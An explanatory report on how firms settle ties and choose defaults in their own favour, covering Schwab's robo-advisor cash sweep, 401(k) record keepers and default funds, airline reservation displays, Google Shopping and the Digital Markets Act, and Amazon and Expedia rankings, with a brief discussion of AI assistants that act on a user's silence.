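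There is little evidence on whether robo-advisors favour affiliated funds, and the closest research concerns human advisors. Boyson (2019) studied firms registered both as brokers and as investment advisors, whose conflicts include affiliated funds and payments from other fund companies. These firms put advisory clients in institutional share classes of the same underperforming funds they offered to brokerage customers. Institutional classes are usually the cheap ones, so a firm could pass a check of its share classes and still leave clients in poor funds. These findings are weak evidence of what an algorithm would do. A portfolio full of the company's own funds isn't proof of harm either, because those funds may be as good and as cheap as any others. Establishing harm would require comparing each fund with the best one available for the same purpose.

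A robo-advisor's broker can earn money on trades through *payment for order flow*, in which a trading firm pays the broker to send it customers' orders. If two trading firms offer about the same price, the broker can send the order to the one that pays. Getting half a cent less per share on 50 shares costs the client 25 cents, too little to notice on any one trade. The payment can also affect how often the robo-advisor trades. A portfolio that has drifted slightly from its plan may do equally well if left alone, but the company gets paid only if the robo-advisor trades.

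The program decides how much cash to hold at an earlier and more important step, when it divides the money among types of asset. A company that owns a bank can *sweep* clients' cash into it, lend the money out and keep the difference between the interest it earns and the interest it pays. The company therefore earns more when the program puts more cash in each portfolio.

### The Schwab case

Charles Schwab's robo-advisor, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. It earned money by keeping part of each client's portfolio in cash and sweeping that cash to an affiliated bank. In its required disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab attributed the amount of cash to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" and promised that the service would seek optimal returns. But the company's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients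 with less money for the same amount of risk. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) adds that Schwab advertised the service as free of both advisory and hidden fees, without telling clients about this drag on their returns.

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, and they had to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on the robo-advisor's disclosures, advertising and marketing. The terms the SEC announced did not limit how much cash a portfolio could hold. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action by Schwab clients accusing the company of violating its fiduciary duty.

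Schwab's defence has some merit. Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* quotes the company as saying it was proud that investors could choose to pay no advisory fee in return for letting it hold some of their money in cash. Suppose a $100,000 portfolio holds $10,000 in cash that earns 0.5 percent, when bonds would have earned 3 percent. The client loses $250 a year, the same as with an advisory fee of 0.25 percent. Some clients may have found that a fair price for the service. But clients can't compare a fee that takes the form of a lower return with what other companies charge, as they could with a stated fee.

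Schwab did more than break a tie in its own favour, because its analysis found that the cash made clients worse off in most conditions. It would have been a tie-break if portfolios with 8 and 10 percent in cash had done equally well in the analysis and Schwab had chosen 10 percent. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab considered its income before the program compared any funds, so an auditor who checked only which fund the program chose for each category would have missed the problem.

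### What the law requires when products are identical

American law holds investment advisors and brokers to different standards. Advisors owe their clients a *fiduciary duty*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit describes as a duty to act in investors' best interest at all times and to disclose all material facts fully and fairly. Brokers who make recommendations to ordinary customers come under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2020. It forbids brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's and requires them to disclose conflicts, weigh costs and reasonably available alternatives, and limit incentives that would tempt their staff to give bad advice. The bonds in Egan's study were all sold before this rule existed.

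When two products are identical but one costs the customer more, both standards favor the cheaper one. The SEC interprets Regulation Best Interest to mean that a broker choosing between identical securities can't recommend the more expensive one. JPMorgan's 9 percent bond would be very hard to defend under that test. An advisor's clients can consent to some conflicts of interest if the advisor explains them clearly enough, but experiments have found that disclosure doesn't reliably protect people.

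The law is less clear when the products also cost the same and only the firm's income differs. A broker who picks the better-paying of two equal funds can argue that this doesn't put anyone's interest *ahead* of the customer's, because the choice makes no difference to the customer. The broker still has to disclose the conflict, but the firm is otherwise fairly free to settle true ties in its own favour. The rules also apply mainly to what the firm offers, so a firm can avoid a comparison by removing one of the options, much as an employer does when it draws up a retirement plan's menu. In late 2018 Commonwealth told its advisors that it would start offering a single share class of each fund, and one advisor noticed that for PIMCO funds it wasn't the cheapest. He could still buy the cheapest class after the planned cutoff, so the change apparently didn't go ahead as announced.

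### The SEC's proposal on predictive technology

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest built into software. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), they would have applied to brokers and advisors that use predictive data analytics, artificial intelligence and similar technology in dealing with investors. The rules were meant to stop firms from using this technology to influence investors in ways that helped the firm and hurt the investor. A firm would have had to identify any use of technology that took its own interests into account, decide whether that use put those interests ahead of investors', and if so eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, rather than only disclose it.

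A robo-advisor that gave its firm's income even a tiny weight when scoring funds would have had a conflict of interest under this proposal. A weight that only decided exact ties might have passed, since the firm could argue that it didn't put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. But the firm would have had to examine and justify the weight, which would have made it harder to keep a hidden tie-break rule. Industry groups objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet.

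The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others. In its notice, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (SEC, 2025), the agency said that it doesn't intend to issue final rules on any of them and would need to issue a new proposal if it wanted to act.

In late 2026 firms are still relying on the general duties. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have pressed SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's views on brokerage and investment advice by AI agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisors in October not to wait for guidance on AI. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that SEC examiners are asking firms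 how they train and supervise staff who use AI. A firm could answer those questions well without knowing how its software chooses between two equal funds.

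## Retirement plan menus and default funds

Employees who save through a workplace retirement plan have to use the funds on a menu that other people chose before they joined, whereas an investor who distrusts one broker can go to another. In the usual American plan, the 401(k), employees set aside part of their pay, employers often add to it, and each employee divides the money among the funds on offer. If an employee doesn't choose, the money goes into the plan's *default* option.

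### Who builds the menu

The employer sponsors the plan and is legally responsible for it. A *record keeper* tracks each employee's account and processes contributions, a trustee holds the assets, and investment managers run the funds. Many plans also offer employees a financial advisor. One company can fill nearly all of these roles. Bazley, Cici and Liao (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest among Affiliated Financial Advisors in 401(k) Plans*, note that record keepers often sell these services as a bundle, and that asset managers dominate the business, with close to 60 percent of 401(k) assets in 2021.

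The employer and the record keeper usually draw up the menu together, and the record keeper's income depends on which funds they choose. The record keeper keeps the whole management fee on its own funds, but outside funds often pay it only a share of theirs, which is called *revenue sharing*. Suppose a plan will hold $10 million in an S&P 500 index fund. The record keeper's fund and an outside fund both charge 0.2 percent a year, and the outside fund would pay the record keeper a quarter of its fee. The record keeper would collect $20,000 a year if its own fund were chosen and $5,000 if the outside fund were. The two funds are equivalent for the employees, who never learn that another fund was considered.

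An employer should be a check on a record keeper that favours its own funds, but Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu point out in *It Pays to Set the Menu* (2015) that the employer may pay less for administration if it allows this. Keeping those funds off the menu wouldn't remove the conflict. In *Mutual Fund Revenue Sharing in 401(k) Plans* (2022), the same economists found that plans were more likely to add outside funds that shared revenue with the record keeper, and less likely to drop them. Plans with revenue sharing cost more overall, and neither lower direct fees nor better returns made up the difference.

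### When the record keeper's own funds do badly

Pool and colleagues collected the menus of 2,494 plans at 1,826 companies from filings for 1998 to 2009. They counted a fund as affiliated if it belonged to the same company as the plan's trustee. In over 90 percent of cases involving a fund company, the trustee was also the record keeper. They ranked each fund against others of its style by its returns over the previous three years.

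Among funds in the bottom tenth, plans dropped 25.5 percent of the outside funds each year but only 13.7 percent of the affiliated ones. In the top tenth, they dropped about 15 percent of both. Affiliated funds might differ from outside funds in other ways, so Pool and colleagues repeated the comparison with funds that were affiliated on some menus and outside funds on others, and found a similar pattern. When plans dropped an affiliated fund, they added another affiliated fund in the same year in 95.7 percent of cases.

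Record keepers protected their own funds most where a replacement was easiest to justify. After allowing for other differences such as size and fees, an affiliated fund's odds of removal were 84 percent of an outside fund's at the top of the ranking, 63 percent in the middle and 47 percent at the bottom. If record keepers had favoured their own funds only in ties, the gap would have been widest among middling funds, where it is hard to say whether a replacement would be better, and would have closed for plainly bad funds.

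Record keepers may have innocent reasons for keeping their own poorly performing funds on the menu. A company knows its own managers and may have good reason to think a bad run will end. Past returns are also noisy, so an honest record keeper could regard a fund with three poor years as practically tied with its rivals and keep it. If affiliated funds survived for these reasons, they should have done reasonably well afterwards.

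Pool and colleagues found that affiliated American stock funds kept on the menu after performing in the bottom tenth fell short by about 3.96 percent over the following year, after adjustment for risk and investment style. Outside funds kept on the menu after an equally bad record did better than the affiliated ones by about a quarter of a percentage point a month. A cruder adjustment, for market risk alone, makes the shortfall smaller but leaves the gap between the two groups about as large.

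This is good evidence that companies didn't keep the funds because of private knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they were protecting their fees or were honestly overconfident about their colleagues. Savers lose the same amount either way. It also doesn't show that affiliated funds are bad in general. Those that stayed on menus performed about as expected on average, and affiliated funds tended to have lower expenses than outside ones, partly because more of them were index funds. The data are also old, and from 2007 to 2009 the favouritism was largely confined to poor performers.

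Employees could have protected themselves by moving their money out of the bad funds, but Pool and colleagues found no sign that they did. An advisor might have told them to, and Bazley and colleagues studied what happened when plans hired one. If the advisor had ties to the record keeper, the plan's risk-adjusted return, weighted by where employees put their money, fell by 21 basis points in the first year and 33 a year after that, compared with plans that had no advisor. Independent advisors had no such effect. The menus hadn't got worse, but employees with access to an affiliated advisor put more of their money into the record keeper's funds, which employees without advice tended to avoid. They also contributed about $125 more a year, but a saver with $50,000 loses $165 a year at 33 basis points.

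### What happens when savers don't choose

Many employees never compare the funds. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a change to automatic enrolment, under which new employees join the plan unless they opt out. Participation rose significantly. A substantial fraction of the participants who joined this way kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, even though few employees hired earlier had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees' taking the default as investment advice. So employees may see a default as a recommendation even if their employer picked it only because the plan needed one.

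Later work found a smaller effect on saving. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only 0.6 percent of income, and automatic increases raised it by 0.2 percent. Extrapolating from employees' first year, much as early studies did, would have put the average effect of automatic enrolment across the nine companies at 2.6 percent instead of 0.6.

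Much of the difference arises because people who were never enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over time and caught up. Employees also change jobs, often before they have earned the right to keep the employer's contributions, and those who left cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts. Many also reject the automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 percent accepted the third, although acceptance stayed at 60 percent or more in plans run by the fund company Vanguard.

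These results concern how much people save. A default fund could well be more persistent, because someone saving too little has a strong reason to save more eventually, while someone in one of two nearly equal funds has almost no reason to move. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Choukhmane in which a cost of about $250 for changing one's contributions helps explain why people leave them unchanged. If changing funds had the same cost, a saver with $20,000 in a fund that charged 0.1 percentage points too much would save $20 a year by switching, and would need more than twelve years to recover the cost. Whoever picks the default could therefore break a tie in its own favour, and the saver could stay in that fund for most of a career.

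### Target-date funds

The most common default is now a *target-date fund*, which holds a mix of stocks and bonds and adjusts that mix as the saver's expected retirement year approaches. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *401(k) Retirement Plans* (2024) that these funds have become the most popular investment among 401(k) savers. Employers told the GAO they chose these funds as defaults for their low fees, diversification and convenience.

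A target-date fund usually invests in other funds, so a company can favour itself both by getting its target-date fund made the default and by filling it with its own funds. AllianceBernstein, an asset manager with a commercial interest in the subject, found in 2018 that 53 percent of smaller plans and 31 percent of large ones used the record keeper's own target-date funds. InvestmentNews' *Some retirement plan record keepers resort to aggressive sales tactics* reports that some record keepers offered employers discounts for using these funds, and that many advisers saw nothing inherently wrong with accepting the discounts. InvestmentNews' *SEC calls out conflicts of interest in TDFs* reports that at the end of 2018, 95 percent of target-date assets were in funds that held only their own company's products.

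Researchers disagree about how much this costs savers. In *Agency Problems in Target-Date Funds*, Sandhya (2011) found that target-date funds lagged behind balanced funds, which hold a steadier mix and can also serve as defaults. The gap came from target-date funds that held expensive, poorly performing funds from their own family. According to PLANADVISER, Massimo Massa, Rabih Moussawi and Andrei Simonov similarly found that target-date funds often buy the more expensive share classes of their own company's funds. Other scholars attacked that study. In ThinkAdvisor's *Retirement Scholars Rip Study Finding Target Date Funds 'Exploit' Investors* (2021), David Blanchett denies that the big providers charge a second layer of fees on top of the underlying funds' fees. Simonov replied that many funds do, and that the choice of share class matters even when they don't.

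The Center for Retirement Research's *Target Date Funds* is more reassuring. It finds that fees are only modestly higher than savers would pay to assemble a similar portfolio themselves, and that returns are broadly in line with those of other mutual funds. These findings are compatible with Sandhya's if most of the harm comes from a minority of funds. An average would hide that harm, but an employee placed in one of those funds would still bear it.

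Target date funds for the same retirement year may not be practically equivalent. Balduzzi and Reuter (2017), in *Heterogeneity in Target Date Funds*, found large differences in risk and return among them. A record keeper that picked its own 2050 fund because it considered all 2050 funds interchangeable would be treating even large differences as ties.

### The order of the list

Employees who do choose their funds usually see them listed alphabetically. *Alphabeticity Bias in 401(k) Investing* (Doellman, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a fund gets about 20 percent more money if it moves up ten places. In the paper's example, the Royce Pennsylvania Mutual fund is eleventh on a menu of thirteen. If it renamed itself American Royce Pennsylvania Mutual, it would come first and attract another $653,000 in an average plan with $32.5 million. Names could matter for other reasons,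 such as a well-known brand, but the same fund also received more money in plans that listed it nearer the top.

The average plan in the data had 20 funds, few enough to read through. According to NAPA, a trade association for plan advisors, the effect appeared even in plans with fewer than ten funds and among employees who worked in finance.

Alphabetical order gives the same funds an advantage in plan after plan, even though nobody chose it to help a particular fund, and fund companies choose their own names. Doellman and colleagues suggest listing funds by expense ratio, cheapest first. Savers who stop at the first acceptable fund would then tend to choose a cheap one, and fund companies would have a reason to offer plans cheaper funds. Fees are a poor way to compare different types of fund, though. A cheap bond fund listed first might draw young savers away from stocks, so it would be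 better to sort by fee within each type.

### What the law requires of a default fund

American pension law requires those who run a plan to act solely in the interest of its members. In 2007, the Department of Labor added a safe harbour for defaults. If the plan uses a *qualified default investment alternative* and meets the other conditions, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fiduciary relief for investments in qualified default investment alternatives* (2010) treats employees who made no choice as having exercised control over their accounts. The employer is then not liable for losses from the default investment.

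The employee must have had a chance to choose investments. The plan must give notice before it first invests the money and again each year, offer a broad range of other investments, and let employees move out of the default at least once every three months. The default can be a target-date fund, a balanced fund or a professionally managed account. The Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) explains that money market and stable value funds may suit some savers but generally don't qualify on their own. The employer remains responsible for selecting and monitoring the default prudently.

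These conditions exclude some unsuitable investments but include no rule for choosing among the many that qualify. The employer doesn't have to choose the cheapest, and it may choose one of the record keeper's own investments.

The department's rules do contain an explicit tie-break provision for another purpose. When two investments would serve the plan's financial interests equally well, those in charge may choose between them on other grounds, such as environmental benefits. *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (Almazora, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the department proposed removing this provision. Without it, an employer with two equally good funds would still have to pick one, and could still be influenced by habit or by the record keeper's suggestion.

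Workers may also soon find it harder to hold employers accountable for the investments they select, under a Trump administration plan described in *Wall Street Wants to Change the Rules for Your 401(k)* (Kiel, 2026). According to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), the final rule reached the White House for review on 5 November. The proposed version protects employers who consider six factors when adding private assets to a menu (performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity), but these factors do not include who earns the fees.

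Chile chooses a default pension provider by auction. Since 2010, pension companies have bid for people entering the system, and the company that offers the lowest fee receives all new members for the next two years. This leaves little room for a hidden preference, because anyone can check which bid was lowest. But a fee auction ignores differences in returns and service, so it works best when regulation has made the competing products similar.

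### An assistant that acts unless the user objects

Suppose an AI assistant tells a customer on Monday that it will renew their home insurance with a particular company on Friday unless they object. Like a default fund, this treats silence as consent. The customer may stay silent because they are busy, or because they take the proposal as advice, as the employees Madrian and Shea studied seem to have done. The rules for default funds suggest sensible protections, such as advance notice, a real list of alternatives and a way to cancel afterwards without a fee.

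The case for acting without an answer is weaker for most assistants, however. Automatic enrolment helps people who might otherwise put off saving for years, whereas a user may lose little if an assistant waits for a reply before booking a holiday. Home insurance that is about to lapse is closer to the pension case. An assistant already in conversation with the user can also easily ask a question. Finally, an employee can move to another fund next quarter and keep the savings, but a traveller who notices the commission after making a non-refundable booking is stuck with the flight.

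In a 401(k), the employer stands between the saver and the record keeper and has a legal duty to the saver. Employees can sue an employer that does this job badly. Someone who downloads a shopping assistant usually has no such intermediary. Plans that offer the employer's own shares also file their menus publicly, which let Pool and colleagues see that different companies treated the same fund differently. An assistant can propose a different default to every user, and no public filing lists the alternatives it passed over.

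## Ranking in search engines, marketplaces and booking sites

A fund gains from a higher place on a retirement plan's menu even though a saver can read all 20 funds on it. Online lists are much longer. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded the searches of 184 frequent Amazon customers and found that the average search returned 76 products. In 72 percent of searches the customer never went past the first page, and customers saw only about half the products on a full page. The order in which a site lists two equally good products therefore determines which of them many shoppers see.

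### How a small difference in score becomes a large difference in clicks

A ranking turns scores into positions and discards the differences between the scores. A hotel that scores 0.812 ranks one place above the next hotel, whether that hotel scores 0.811 or 0.4. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) that even a system with perfect knowledge of relevance has to break ties, and that people may give far more attention to one position than to the next.

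Researchers call the attention a position attracts its *exposure*. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) uses a standard formula that gives position j an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j). First place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and fourth 0.43. If 10,000 clicks were divided among four practically tied hotels in proportion to exposure, the hotel listed first would get about 3,900 and the one listed fourth about 1,700.

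| Hotel | Score | Clicks when the site ranks by score | Clicks when the site shuffles the four for each search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.812 | 3,904 | 2,500 |
| B | 0.811 | 2,463 | 2,500 |
| C | 0.810 | 1,952 | 2,500 |
| D | 0.809 | 1,681 | 2,500 |

Hotel A scores 0.4 percent higher than hotel D but gets 2.3 times as many clicks. If D pays a commission and the site adds 0.004 to D's score in return, D moves from last to first. Its clicks more than double, and the travellers who choose it lose almost nothing.

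The formula is only a rule of thumb. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a public exercise in ranking documents fairly, assumes that attention at least halves with each step down the list. If it exactly halved, A would get 53 percent of the clicks and D 7 percent.

No single list can give the four hotels equal exposure, but a site can equalise it over many searches by changing the order. The TREC organisers defined their target as the average exposure over every order that never places a less relevant document above a more relevant one, so only tied documents swap places. This rule would not change the order of the hotels in the table, because no two have exactly the same score. The site first needs an indifference band, which sets the score differences it will ignore.

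Singh and Joachims discuss another target, exposure in proportion to relevance. That would give each of the four hotels about 2,500 clicks without any band. But it would give a hotel that scored 0.4 about half as much exposure as hotel A. Although this may be fair to the hotel, it is bad for the traveller.

Top results also get more clicks because they are usually better, so click counts alone exaggerate the effect of position. Raluca Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) separated the two causes by using Expedia searches in which the site had ordered hotels at random. Hotels in higher positions got more clicks, but once a traveller had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. Position seems to matter mainly because it determines which options people consider, and an assistant that names only one hotel controls this completely.

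### Airline reservation screens

From the mid-1970s, several airlines put computer terminals in travel agents' offices for looking up and booking flights. The largest system was American Airlines' SABRE, followed by United's Apollo. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), travel agencies accounting for 43 percent of the industry's revenue used SABRE, and agencies accounting for 27 percent used Apollo. The terminals also listed rivals' flights, since agents would have had little use for a system that showed only one airline.

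The court described one way to bias such a list. Suppose a customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at noon, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. United's system could add a 30-minute penalty to every rival flight, treat Frontier's as if it left at 12:30, and list its own first. This works like treating flights within 30 minutes of each other as tied and settling every tie in favor of the system's owner.

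The two flights were tied for a customer who didn't care about half an hour, and the agent could see the true departure times. But the screen had room for only eight flights, so enough small penalties could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, where an agent might not look. The court remarked that the advantage would seem small but was apparently worth millions of dollars in extra revenue. According to a later notice in the Federal Register (2002), a few passengers more or less can decide whether a flight makes a profit, which helps explain why the advantage was worth so much.

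Airlines also promoted flights that were plainly worse. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that employees at American noticed that travel agents tended to choose the first flight listed even when it wasn't the best, and called their work on the display "screen science". Agents and competitors complained that the first flight was often an American one that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the competitive reason for building the system was to display American's flights preferentially and gain market share from it.

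The best-known measurement of the effect is a 1983 analysis for United, cited in GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986). It concluded that United earned 13 percent more revenue from a travel agency that used Apollo than it would have if the agency had used another airline's system. United later argued that about half of this was revenue it had avoided losing to a rival's system. The figure also includes effects other than list order. For example, Apollo gave agents better information about the last seats on United's flights, and agents may have favoured the airline whose system they used. GAO thought the data were too poor to produce its own estimate.

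The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, issued rules in 1984 that took effect that November. The rules prohibited airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights. They also required systems to consider a minimum number of connecting airports, charge all airlines the same booking fees, and reveal their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. United challenged the rules in court and lost.

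Owners then looked for criteria that didn't name an airline but favored their own schedules. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) notes that American had asked for other systems to give less weight to total travel time. American's internal documents showed that this criterion tended to push its flights down. Apollo relied heavily on how close a flight's departure was to the requested time, which often put an inconvenient connection above a flight that didn't require changing planes. This helped United and US Airways, which ran many connecting flights through hubs.

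So even though owners could not favour an airline by name, they could still choose ranking criteria that suited its flights. In 1997 the department therefore required every display either to give significant weight to total travel time or to rank single-plane flights above connections. It postponed a broader proposal that all ranking criteria should be rationally related to what travellers want. Some years earlier it had refused to prescribe one set of criteria, partly because it doubted there was a single best way to list flights.

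The GAO reports that United and American also profited from booking fees, which they raised sharply when they introduced the uniform charges that the rules required. By 2002 airlines no longer owned two of the four systems, and many travellers were booking on airlines' own websites. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the department decided in 2004 to abolish all the rules and rely on market forces. A later regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *Prohibition on undisclosed display bias*, allows a booking site to favour an airline if the site discloses this.

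### Google Shopping

*Self-preferencing* means that a platform favours its own products over rivals' products in a ranking or recommendation. In the most important case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for abusing its dominance in search to favour its comparison-shopping service, which shows what different shops charge for a product.

Google favoured its own shopping service in two ways. It put its own shopping results in a box at or near the top of the page, with pictures and prices. Rival comparison sites could appear only as ordinary text links, and Google's algorithms demoted many of those links, for instance because the sites had little original content. Google didn't apply these algorithms to its own service. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results.

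By the Commission's figures, the first page of search results gets about 95 percent of clicks on ordinary results, and the top result on the second page gets about 1 percent. Moving a result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half, which suggests that clicks depend on position as well as relevance. After certain demotions, traffic to some rival sites fell suddenly by 85 percent in the United Kingdom and by as much as 92 percent in Germany.

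Google did much more than break ties. A tie-break would have put Google's service just above an equally good rival, but rivals appeared three pages further down. The Commission also had evidence that Google's service didn't deserve its position. An early version, Froogle, attracted few users, and an internal document from 2006 stated that it "simply doesn't work". But the Commission didn't compare the services search by search to establish which was better for the shopper. It objected that Google exempted its own service from the criteria it applied to rivals.

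Google appealed, arguing among other things that the boxes improved its search results. The General Court largely rejected the appeal in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment and the fine on 10 September 2024. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company doesn't necessarily break competition law by treating its own products better, and that the circumstances matter. In Google's case, those circumstances included its overwhelming share of the search market and the difficulty of replacing the traffic it sent to other sites.

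To comply with the 2017 decision, Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the box. That gave them access to the best position on the page, but because places were allocated partly by bid, a service could win one over an equally useful competitor by bidding more.

### Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act

The Google Shopping case took seven years to go from the decision to the final judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids much of the argument by setting rules in advance for *gatekeepers*, the large platforms that the Commission designates. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from third parties, and requires it to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. The Commission doesn't have to prove that users or competitors were harmed.

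The article is therefore stricter about ties than the American rules on investment advice, which leave a broker fairly free to pick whichever of two equal funds pays the broker more. A gatekeeper that always lists its own service first when a rival's is equally good would appear to break Article 6(5), since two practically tied services are very similar. However, the article covers only a gatekeeper's own offerings, not those of an unrelated seller that pays it a commission.

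The Act's definition of ranking also fits AI advisors, because it includes the prominence that virtual assistants give to products and services, even if the user receives only one result. The obligation applies only to designated gatekeepers, so this article doesn't restrict how an assistant ranks options if its company isn't a gatekeeper for the service in question.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, became a gatekeeper in September 2023 and had to comply from 7 March 2024. The Commission opened proceedings less than three weeks later and sent Alphabet its preliminary findings in March 2025. In its yearly report that month, Alphabet maintained that it already complied and confirmed that it had made no further changes.

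On 23 July 2026 the European Commission, in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), found that Google Search still treated Alphabet's own services more favourably in its ranking. The favoured services were shopping comparison, flights, trains, lodging, local places in Google Maps, translation, sports results and games. The decision orders Alphabet to stop and to explain how it plans to comply, and provides for recurring penalty payments to compel compliance. The Commission fined Google €890 million that day, although the United States was threatening new tariffs, according to *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (Euronews, 2026). The fine also punishes restrictions on app developers in Google's Play Store, according to *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026).

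### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside those of other companies. Farronato and colleagues studied whether it ranks its own brands higher than it should. Earlier tests had mostly used automated searches, but Amazon personalises its results, so the researchers had customers install a browser extension that recorded what each one saw. The data contain 228,281 results from 3,019 searches.

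About a fifth of the searches returned at least one Amazon brand. In those searches, Amazon's products ranked 33rd on average and other products 43rd. Much of that gap is easy to justify, because Amazon's products were cheaper and had better ratings. After allowing for price, ratings, delivery, availability and how well the product matched the search terms, Farronato and colleagues found that an Amazon brand still ranked 3.84 places higher than a comparable product. Sponsored products, whose sellers pay for prominence, ranked 6.55 places higher. Famous brands such as Duracell and Pampers got no clear advantage, so brand recognition probably doesn't explain Amazon's advantage.

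A difference of 3.84 places matters more near the top of the ranking. By the exposure formula above, a product that rises from fifth to first gets 2.6 times as much attention, while one that rises from fortieth to thirty-sixth gets 3 percent more. Amazon brands were 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear among the first ten results, which made up 17.9 percent of all results.

Other researchers' estimates of self-preferencing differ widely. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* found that Amazon's own products ranked 24 places higher than others with similar basic characteristics, across more than 8 million search results on 22 Amazon domains. The advantage fell from about 30 places to about 20 soon after the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, which suggests that some of it had been Amazon's choice. But researchers who measured an offer's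 visibility across a whole marketplace, rather than its rank in particular searches, found almost no self-preferencing on three of Amazon's national sites.

One reason for the disagreement is that a product may have merits that outsiders can't observe. Farronato and colleagues had no data on how often customers clicked on or bought each product, and an unbiased algorithm could well use both. For this reason, Waldfogel (2024) warns that comparing ranks may not provide convincing evidence of bias. He also cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 lawsuit, in which the agency accuses Amazon of ranking its own products above ones it knows are better. If the agency can prove that, it will have shown what the rank studies can't, that Amazon was promoting worse products and not merely favoring its own in ties.

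Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) propose calling a ranking biased if another order would produce more total value for shoppers and sellers, with some weight on each group. This is a sensible way to find harmful rankings, but it can't detect favouritism between exactly tied options. Suppose two kettles are worth the same to shoppers and earn their makers the same profit. Putting one above the other moves sales between the makers but doesn't change the total value for either shoppers or sellers, so a platform could always rank its own kettle first without being counted as biased. The comparison of ranks may detect this favouritism, but it can't rule out a hidden difference in quality.

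### The featured offer

When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon selects one as the *featured offer*, also known as the Buy Box, and shoppers who click the main purchase button buy from that seller. Most shoppers never see that they had a choice of seller. The Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit alleges that nearly 98 percent of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box.

ProPublica's *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First. But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn't.* (2016) examined 250 frequently purchased products. For about three quarters of them, Amazon gave the featured place to itself or to a seller that paid to use its delivery service, even when others offered the product for substantially less. A shopper who bought every featured offer would have paid nearly 20 percent more than one who always took the cheapest. The offers were not tied on price, though some shoppers, probably not all,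 would pay more for Amazon's delivery and returns. At the time, Amazon's price comparison left out shipping costs for its own offers but included them for many other sellers.

In December 2022 Amazon made commitments to the European Commission to end an investigation. It promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to display a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. The second promise helps shoppers when the offers are not tied, but a seller whose price and delivery match the featured offer is still not displayed and has to rely on Amazon treating sellers equally.

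Amazon has since added an AI shopping assistant, Rufus, and shoppers can also get advice from general chatbots. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, and the products they bought had no better ratings. Zac and Gal think this happened because chatbots direct people to established brands, while Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers. User ratings are a crude measure of quality, so some of the more expensive clothes may have been better. The result shows that moving from a list to a conversation changes which products get exposure, even if sellers don't pay for it.

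### Booking sites that count commission

Google and Amazon have mostly denied favouring themselves. Expedia has been more open about its own interest, partly because European law requires platforms to explain their rankings. It has told travellers that, in its default order, the compensation a property pays may affect how it ranks among properties with similar offers, which is a tie-break rule in Expedia's favour.

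As with the two $180 flights, the rule costs the traveller nothing at current prices if the hotels are equivalent. But the explanation doesn't define "similar", so a traveller can't tell whether the rule applies to hotels whose prices differ by $2 or by $20.

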